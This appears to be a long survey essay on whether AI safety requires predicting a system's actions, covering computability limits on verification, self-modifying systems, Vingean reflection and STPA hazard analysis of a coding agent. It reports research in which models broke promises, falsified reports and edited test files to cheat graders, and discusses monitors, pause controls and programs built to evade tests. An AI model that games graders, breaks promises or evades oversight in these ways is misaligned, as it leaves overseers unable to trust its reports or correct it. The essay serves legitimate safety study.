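Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. CSER responds that even a system more capable than humans need not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the calculations they do.

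Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the theorem allows for predictable AI systems, but they think that anyone who builds a highly intelligent system has to show that it is predictable. In their view, a strict proof of safety is possible only if the system cannot simulate every program, and they cite work showing that language models with an external memory can do this.

That condition is stricter than necessary. A program that can simulate every other program will still never open a door if none of its instructions opens doors, so its designer can rule out that action without being able to predict, in general, what the program will compute. This helps less with a chatbot, which produces good and dangerous advice by the same means, so its designer has no separate instruction for dangerous advice to leave out.

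The calculator example therefore refutes the claim that computability theory makes every capable system unpredictable. It does not show that anyone can predict a trained language model, which lacks the written specification that makes a calculator easy to verify. Sevilla and Burden themselves expect complex AI systems to have unintended consequences, which they regard as a serious source of risk.

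### What finite evidence can settle

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out more exactly what a checker can and cannot establish. In its setup, an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper decides which may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read all the code, and can take as long as necessary. Each verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For example, the certificate that a program performs a forbidden action might be the number of steps after which it does so, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps.

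Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately:

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never opens a safe. | Yes | No |
| What it publishes does not depend on a secret. | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request. | No | No |

An observer can see a program open the safe, but a program that hasn't opened it after a thousand steps might still do so on the next one. Leaks are harder to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a word when the secret is "yes" and has so far published nothing when the secret is "no". It may be leaking the secret, or the second run may be slower. With the third rule, an unanswered request may still get an answer, and answering one request doesn't mean the program will answer the next.

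Pérez-Acle's clearest example is a program based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program checks the even numbers in order (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on) and opens the safe if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved that none exists. As a result, nobody can certify that the program is safe, even though its code is short and easy to read and its author understands every line.

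When Pérez-Acle ran this program for a million steps, it passed every test. A second program, which tested the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed the same kind of test at step 1,001. The Goldbach program could still be proved safe, because a proof of the conjecture would serve as the missing certificate. But the theorem rules out a method that finds such certificates for all safe programs.

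Any reliable set of rules also fails to certify some harmless program about as long as the rules themselves. Pérez-Acle constructs one that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would open the safe, so reliable rules never certify it. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm.

The theorem still allows a procedure to confirm compliance with a rule when a finite record of visible events establishes compliance and no later event can undo it. For example, a procedure can confirm that a system "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never leaks", because a leak could always happen later. If a designer can turn a prohibition into a required first step, a checker can confirm that the step was taken.

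### Deadlines and typical programs

Real programs have limited time, and a gatekeeper that only needs to know whether a program opens the safe within T steps can find out by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of the verdict on it. The program runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act is wrong, so a checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on this program.

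The finite memory of real computers does not make programs much easier to predict. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so a checker can in principle run it until it stops or repeats a state. But with only 100 bits, a checker that went through a billion states per second could need about 40 trillion years.

Pérez-Acle also tested how often this problem arises in ordinary programs, using 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action, and most of those did so early. Watching for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, the share missed fell to 2.9% after 16 steps and 0.2% after 32. Watching for 64 steps missed two programs in the whole sample, and 128 steps missed none.

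Running the test for leaks longer did not remove one kind of error. The test still wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. These programs published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so at any moment one run was ahead of the other.

Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them by doing the opposite of their verdicts, with time budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that used the whole budget was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

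The 1.6% does not estimate how often an AI system would do harm, because random strings of instructions are not a sample of what AI systems write. Together, the two experiments show that short tests work well unless a program has been designed to evade them, in which case they fail completely. How much the theorems matter for a trained model therefore depends partly on whether its harmful behaviour is related to how people test it.

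### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Most gatekeepers do not have to judge every program correctly. Let P be the set of all programs that the rules permit, and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

So A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. Safe programs that are not in O may be left out. Suppose the gatekeeper only has to admit programs that load a number and return it. These are easy to recognise from their text, and they all obey the three rules.

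Several existing systems work this way. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, and it rejects some safe ones too. Proof-carrying code is a scheme that requires whoever submits a program to supply the proof. The Ethereum blockchain instead limits how much computation each transaction may use.

A test that admits no unsafe programs also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle applied a crude test to every possible machine with three, four or five states, admitting only those that contained no forbidden action. The test never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five.

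As with a narrow operating domain, the designer decides which behaviour to foresee and excludes everything else.

### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. But designers can start with a few components proven to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They can build infinitely many systems this way without having to check the alignment of each one afterwards.

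Melo and colleagues' first requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network meets it because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. If inputs are L bits long, there are 2ᴸ of them, and a tester could in principle check the output for each one. Melo and colleagues suggest running a judge function on every output and replacing any that fails with a harmless default, which takes less computation. If the network always halts and the judge and the default are correct, the combined system is aligned by construction.

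Loops can break this guarantee. A language model writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing in the model ensures that it will produce one, so developers impose a maximum length. An AI agent puts the model inside another loop, in which each output can lead to an action and then to a new input. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. There should be few enough final states, perhaps about 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

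According to the paper, halting makes a system's alignment decidable, though deciding it may be impractical, but does not make the system aligned. An agent that stops after an hour can still do a lot of damage in that time.

The judge function is a bigger problem. One that keeps a score between 0 and 1 is easy to write because it needs no knowledge of the world, but one that blocks harmful medical advice has to predict what would happen to a patient who followed the advice. The designer still has to foresee the effects of each output, even though they no longer have to predict what the model will output.

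### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting systems to finite, halting machines does not solve the problem either. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks that humans can. A verifier can check one fixed, finite configuration by exhaustive search, although this may take impossibly long. But an AGI that modifies itself could end up in many different configurations, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can certify a safety property for all finite configurations at once.

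Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a function Φ that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further technical conditions hold, no general procedure can determine in advance whether the next version will be as safe as the present one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, which is whether a program's safety status stays the same after the change.

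Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that a system's safety can be certified permanently only if its behaviour has stopped changing. This goes further than the theorem. A program that prints 1, then rewrites itself to print 2, then 3, and so on, never stops changing its behaviour, but anyone can prove that it will never print a negative number. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular series of versions. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that designers can avoid the theorem's limit by allowing only a small set of modifications, which reduces the system's capacity to improve itself.

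Another argument is that a weak AI supervisor can check only part of what a system does, so it would miss a system that behaves well in that part and badly elsewhere. For instance, version t of a system might handle every input from 0 to t correctly and fail on all later ones. If testers check only inputs 0 to t for each version t, every version gets a perfect score despite being unsafe. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem would itself be an AGI and would need its own supervisor.

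In this argument, someone designs the evasive system around the tests. Whether a real system would also evade them is an empirical question, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges, and no general theorem can settle it.

### The self-prediction argument

Since the computability theorems leave particular systems open, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a second argument that is supposed to apply to each highly intelligent system individually. It concerns deliberation, the process of making up one's mind by weighing reasons:

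1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that affect how likely it is to leave the target set.
3. Therefore there can be no such algorithm.

They support the second premise with three others:

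- **2.1** An algorithm that predicts the system's behaviour can predict the results of any deliberation that makes outcomes outside the target set more or less likely.
- **2.2** A sufficiently intelligent system can make use of any computational mechanism that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
- **2.3** The safety-prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the system it applies to.

The first premise rests on an intuition. Predicting a deliberation means knowing its result before going through it, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that nothing can replace weighing the reasons. They do not deny that someone else, with enough knowledge of a person's brain, might be able to tell whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the person choosing would need much more effort to work this out from their own brain states than to simply decide.

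Premises 2.2 and 2.3 are open to challenge. Designers might keep the algorithm, or the system's own code, out of the system's reach. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this ad hoc, since nobody knows how to build a system that can learn flexibly but cannot learn one particular thing. The algorithm might also be more complex than the system without being intelligent. They call this purely stipulative, but brute-force checking is a familiar example. A program that works through every position in a small board game may do far more calculation than a good player without having any judgement. Pérez-Acle's work suggests that a checker may have to be large to be certain. A checker that is always right about every program with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits or more itself.

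Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out the most important limitation of their argument. If "with certainty" became "with high probability", the first premise would be false, because people often predict their own decisions quite well. One of the two can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. The argument therefore does not rule out probabilistic prediction. Their only objections to relying on such prediction are their demand for a provable margin of error and their reading of the good regulator theorem. The argument is also compatible with probabilistic safety claims, such as aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, provided that someone can justify the number.

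It is also doubtful that predicting whether an outcome will stay in the target set requires predicting the deliberation. Suppose the person choosing dinner has no meat in the kitchen and the shops are shut. A flatmate can be sure that dinner will be vegetarian without knowing whether it will be pasta or ratatouille. The person choosing can also be sure of this before considering either dish. This is consistent with the first premise, because nobody has predicted the choice.

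Premise 2.1 covers only deliberations that could lead outside the target set, and here there are none. The argument therefore applies only to systems that could choose a harmful outcome and are safe because they choose not to.

Even for those systems, predicting a broad feature of a result may take much less work than predicting the result itself. For example, we can tell that 48,213 times 7,706 is even without multiplying the numbers. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would need to show that predicting whether a decision is harmful never takes much less work than predicting the decision, and an intuition about weighing reasons is not enough to show this.

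In the dinner example, the flatmate's prediction fails if the person choosing thinks of ordering a takeaway. A more capable system would be better at finding options its designer had overlooked, so it would be harder to keep safe by limiting its options.

### Yampolskiy on unpredictability and control

Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist, gives a shorter argument in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions. He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot precisely and consistently predict which specific actions it will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

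Predicting a system's decisions shows that a person is as capable as the system only if the person can predict practically every decision without help. A chess beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, despite being a much weaker player. A researcher could also learn a system's decision by running a copy of it in isolation, even if the researcher could not have reached that decision alone.

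The conclusion also applies only to specific actions. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes several people who think much else would remain predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen, for instance, argues that the laws of physics would still rule out many possible futures.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in irreducible and therefore unpredictable ways, a conclusion similar to Yampolskiy's. A process is irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that some irreducible physical processes become predictable when an observer ignores the small-scale details. Whether an irreducible system is unpredictable therefore depends on how much detail the prediction has to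 include.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) concludes that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify and control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He argues that people can at best make advanced AI safer, and that this is not enough when human extinction is a possible outcome.

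Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, had objected that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Separately, a system that is not 100% safe may still be safe enough. A one in ten chance of extinction and a one in a trillion chance both fall short of perfect safety, but few people would treat them alike, and impossibility proofs do not show which is closer to the actual risk.

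### Errors that outrun correction

Forrest Landry argues for the same pessimism on the basis of physical side effects. An AI system that maintained itself would constantly affect its surroundings in many small ways. Changes that happened to help its machinery survive would tend to persist and accumulate. Computer hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, so over time conditions would come to suit the hardware rather than people.

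Landry argues that the system would fall behind if it tried to correct the harmful effects. Tracking everything one component does takes several more components, which have side effects too. Correction also comes after a delay, during which a small effect can grow into a large one.

Critics reply that a capable system with good goals would notice and prevent this process, for example by designing successors with very strong error correction. Landry's supporters answer that a code for repairing flipped bits does not detect whether a large group of components has started to do something harmful.

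The point about the codes is fair, but a controller does not need to track every effect, just as a fuse does not. Landry would have to show that the effects that matter to people grow faster than anyone could correct them, and the informal versions of the argument include no rate for the growth or the correction.

### Whether to build such systems

If Landry is right, no design for a self-maintaining AI would stay safe, and the only protection would be not to build one. In 2022, Yampolskiy took a similar position on superintelligence but would permit narrow systems that people can verify. The computability theorems by themselves support neither conclusion, because they apply equally to phone apps. They better support more modest policies. Pérez-Acle recommends accepting only what a checker can confirm or else enforcing the rules while the program runs, and Melo and colleagues want designers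 to build the guarantees in from the start.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people should at least prepare for the possibility that AGI can never be made safe. Safety research would then have to concentrate on preventing AGI. Researchers would need a way to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, and governments would need a way to stop the dangerous ones. They point to nuclear weapons as evidence that political will can slow the spread of a technology. They also worry that an effective ban would restrict liberty, since it might limit the power of personal computers. Their argument relies on intuitions that may be wrong, so they do not want it to discourage present work on safety.

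In a shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn compares AGI to fire. People learned to use fire safely for limited tasks without changing its nature, and being able to make fire was never a reason to make as much of it as possible.

One commenter replied that most people who work on alignment had given up on guarantees long ago, so proving them impossible changed little. Another objected that Kuhn had moved from "unpredictable" to "unsafe" without defining safety. Kuhn answered that a system is dangerous if nobody knows what it is trying to achieve, and that such ignorance is a reason for caution.

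## The case that designers need not foresee individual actions

Kuhn's answer suggests that if a system is dangerous because nobody knows what it is trying to achieve, a designer who does know may not have to predict each of its actions. Many safety engineers instead try to foresee only the dangerous states a system could get into, however it gets there. Both approaches still require foresight, but much less than predicting everything the system will do.

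### Knowing the aim but not the moves

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give two reasons why Deep Blue's programmers could not have written down its moves in advance. There are too many chess positions to list, and if the programmers had entered the move they thought best in each one, the machine would have played no better than they did, which was not well enough to beat Kasparov. To build a stronger player, they had to give up predicting its individual moves. They could still justifiably expect those moves to lead towards positions that count as wins under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it concerns the distant results of a move rather than the move itself.

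Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, shows that this expectation involves more than guesses about individual moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something the observer missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing how a player chooses its moves therefore helps to predict the result, even if it does not help to predict the next move.

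Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend the argument to AI systems that work in many different settings. No simple list of permitted actions could cover them all, so a designer would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, for example by requiring actions that do not harm humans. A toaster cannot meet such a specification because it cannot predict what will happen to the bread. An AI system would have to forecast the consequences of its actions itself, which moves some of the forecasting from the designer to the machine.

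In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designer to an engineer who has no idea whether a new aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who insists that it is very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general system. Designers would verify what the system is trying to do instead of checking its behaviour in every setting, and would need a procedure that never declares an unsafe system safe.

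Chess is an unusually easy case because its rules define a win exactly. In other settings, a system can achieve its stated aim in a way that nobody wanted. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The program instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell knew the program's aim because they had set it, but the aim did not rule out using a signal from elsewhere. Knowing a system's aim is therefore enough for safety only if the aim covers everything the designer cares about.

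### Approving an agent without knowing its actions

Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make highly capable AI safe, asked how an agent could justifiably approve a more intelligent one, such as an improved version of its own program. The first agent cannot check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning about a smarter agent without working out all its actions in advance Vingean reflection.

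Yampolskiy used much the same observation to conclude that nobody can predict a superintelligence, while Soares and Fallenstein ask what someone could still establish about one. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by the two researchers, explains why they studied agents that rely on formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real systems would act only on such proofs, but considered these agents the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

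In a simple version of the model, the parent builds a successor that takes an action b only if it can prove the statement "b is safe". The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor can prove is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

This would approve all the successor's actions without listing them. The second step fails if parent and successor use the same rules of proof, because the parent would then have to trust its own rules. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. A system that trusted itself about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The parent can safely trust the successor's proof that b is safe only if it can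 prove b safe itself, so it again has to check each action separately. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The parent could instead build a successor with slightly weaker rules of proof, but each later successor would then be weaker still. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that earlier work had found two ways to avoid this. Both produce an endless chain in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's power of proof falls below a chosen level.

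*Vingean Reflection*, a post about a MIRI workshop on the subject, describes a different fault in one of these solutions. An agent has to press a button once, but it trusts its future self to do so and puts it off. Its future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. Later versions also avoid this problem, but they limit what an agent can trust. In one design, the agent trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one.

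The results are also narrow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that they apply only to limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that look for a good enough option rather than the best one. The results show that approving an agent without predicting its actions is logically possible, at least in simple cases. They do not help much with a trained neural network, which comes with no proof that its actions are safe and no written goal that a proof could refer to.

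### The objection from utility functions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to relying on known goals to predict what a system will do. They argue that predicting from a utility function is circular if the function only summarises behaviour, and that finding out what a system has learned already requires prediction. A utility function written by engineers would avoid both problems, but the most capable systems do not have one. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves, so their success is weak evidence that designers can know the aims of a trained model.

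The best reply is that designers can learn about a system's aims by experiment. A summary of behaviour is circular only if someone uses it to explain the behaviour it summarises. A gardener who has seen rabbits eat carrots in a hundred gardens can predict what they will do in the next one. As Arbital points out, if a short description fits what an agent's actions have achieved so far, an observer can expect similar results in future without knowing which actions will produce them.

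The same applies to learned aims. The robot in the labyrinth would behave the same way in training whether it aimed to solve labyrinths or preferred red ground, so an engineer could not tell the two aims apart by running more training of the same kind. But the engineer could put a pot of red paint in a test labyrinth and see whether the robot starts painting. The engineer has to think of both possible aims but does not have to predict the robot's route.

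Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that the engineer is still making a prediction, since the robot might behave differently outside the test. That is true. Designers still need prediction, but they may need to predict only which of a few aims a system will follow. The experiment also cannot reveal an aim that the engineer never considered. How much this matters depends on whether such experiments work on real models.

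### Measuring a trained model's aims

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report an experiment of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and describe it in full in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards outputs an automated grader scores highly. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In one case, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model returned 4.

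To separate the two aims, the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, all written as if certain claims were true. They did this rather than describe the grader's preferences in the request, because a capable model may recognise such a description as a test. They call what the model learns from these documents a belief, and they judge it by its effect on behaviour.

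The design has three steps:

1. Choose a feature f that a model's answer may or may not have. One example is building a list in a single line of code instead of with a loop, which is purely a matter of style.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers f and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
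3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often f appears.

If R is the share of answers that have the feature, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, other party opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, other party prefers it)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers added the opposing party because, in early trials where the documents gave only one party's preferences, they could not tell whom a model was trying to please. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law preferred single-line lists. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and it changed its style.

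They then checked the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available parameters: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. The version trained to please the grader favoured it by 81 percentage points when the grader and the user disagreed. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user sided slightly more with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's tendency to favour the grader. They may be right, but the method still did not always recover a known aim.

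The main experiment used four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. The researchers also tested honesty by having a supervisor ask the model to promise not to use an editing tool it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

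| | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in promise-breaking between the two sets of documents grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it saw any documents, the late copy broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. It became honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said its developers wanted something else. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that the model valued keeping promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

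Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, whose training had taught them to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

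These results are good evidence that researchers can learn something about a trained model's aims without predicting its individual actions. They do not yet amount to the verification that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. If the method finds no gap, the model may have no preference for the grader, or the documents may have failed to implant the beliefs. The researchers also worry that more capable models might recognize the beliefs as implanted.

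The method also compares only parties the researchers have thought of, so some other influence on the model might be stronger than all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several aims close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues also point out in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals may shift gradually when it works for a long time without supervision, and that the resulting changes in behaviour may be hard to notice.

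### Accidents in which no part fails

Designers can also try to foresee dangerous states without knowing what the system is trying to achieve. The best-known version is the system safety approach of Nancy Leveson, an American engineer. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that older methods of hazard analysis, which look for ways each part might fail, work well only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. In systems with a lot of software, many accidents happen even though every part meets its specification.

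The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, is one of their examples. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. But the programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part was broken.

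The Warsaw accident follows the same pattern. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so the braking software had to make sure that the aircraft was on the ground before they could deploy. Thomas (2018) notes that the software worked exactly as its designers intended. But this safeguard contributed to a different hazard, because the reversers did not deploy for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Airbus later lowered the weight that the software required on the wheels from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

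### Safety as constraints that someone enforces

Leveson and Thomas therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, and as a problem of control. Designers state constraints that the system must always obey, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and make sure that a controller (a person, program or organisation) enforces each one. A single constraint covers many chains of events that nobody has listed. For example, an air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging can redirect one without knowing whether the cause is a storm, a faulty instrument or a pilot's mistake.

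*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies these ideas to AI and sets out four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and feedback about its state. According to Leveson, accidents often happen because the controller's model does not match reality.

Dobbe's examples include a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. Like the crash that Rueß and Burton describe, it involved a white truck against a bright sky, but the American accident investigators also criticised a much more general flaw, which was that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A designer could have required the car to keep its driver attentive without thinking of white trucks. An attentive driver might still not have braked in time, and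 Sterz and colleagues observed that people find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens.

### An analysis of a coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstruct a typical company from public documents and assume it already has monitoring, human review and restrictions on what the agent may run.

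Carlucci and colleagues start their analysis with six losses, meaning outcomes that the company would regard as unacceptable, including the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. They then list eight hazards, one of which is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. They reverse this hazard to form a constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.

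Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who can give which instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe. Dobbe lists four kinds of control error, and an instruction to pause the coding agent could go wrong in each of these ways:

| Control error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction. | A monitor flags a dangerous change, but the agent keeps running. |
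| The instruction is itself unsafe. | An engineer pauses the agent halfway through a repair, while a security check is off. |
| The timing is wrong. | The pause comes after the agent has deleted the data. |
| The instruction ends too soon or lasts too long. | An engineer restarts the agent before anyone has undone its changes. |

Finally, analysts ask what could lead to each error and add constraints to prevent it. If a late pause might result from slow monitoring, for example, the company could make the agent wait for approval before it deletes anything. In a related analysis of companies' published safety rules, Carlucci and colleagues questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough, given how fast an agent can act. They also found that the rules named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could reduce it, though public documents may simply omit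 that person.

The analysts never have to predict what code the agent will write. The hazard of mismatched safeguards covers any mismatch, whether it comes from a new version of the model, an extra permission or a skill that nobody noticed during testing. But somebody still has to recognise the mismatch when it occurs, which means knowing what the model can do and how it behaves without supervision. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may score well on safety tests because it does what the grader rewards. The company would then get misleading feedback and might relax its safeguards when it should tighten them. A designer who relies on a list of hazards may therefore still need to know something about the system's aims.

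### When the list of hazards is incomplete

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods had found and many more. In some cases, an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA identified its cause. These results are encouraging, though they come from the method's developers. They also show only that STPA finds more scenarios than the older methods, since nobody can count the hazards that every method missed.

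Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different sets of hazards from the same documents. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to open analysts' judgements to inspection. They used a separate method to look for dangers that build up slowly, and found that ordinary variations in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards without any single unsafe instruction.

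Analysts can also draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) observes that engineers have begun to use language models to help with STPA, but that they analyse only the aircraft or the infusion pump, never the tool itself. The paper applies STPA to such a tool and finds new hazards, such as someone tampering with a system's description and so steering the analysis, or the tool issuing a report that still contains errors.

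Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of past disasters and their lessons for AI, agree that designers often assume a smaller range of behaviour than the real system is capable of. But they find that before many famous disasters, people knew about the hazards and did not act on them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, so identifying more hazards would not have helped.

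Designers can avoid having to foresee every path to a dangerous state only if somebody can detect or block the state itself. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, so they had foreseen the right kind of harm. But they used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care black patients needed. The developers had no feedback that would have revealed the bias regardless of its cause.

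If a hazard is missing from the list, no controller has the job of preventing it, and the existing constraints may make matters worse. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State whose anti-theft device disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but when the car ferries serving the state's islands set off, it disabled the rental cars parked on board. Nobody could drive them off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The tow trucks could move the cars even though nobody had foreseen why they would not start.

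## The case for protecting against failures nobody foresaw

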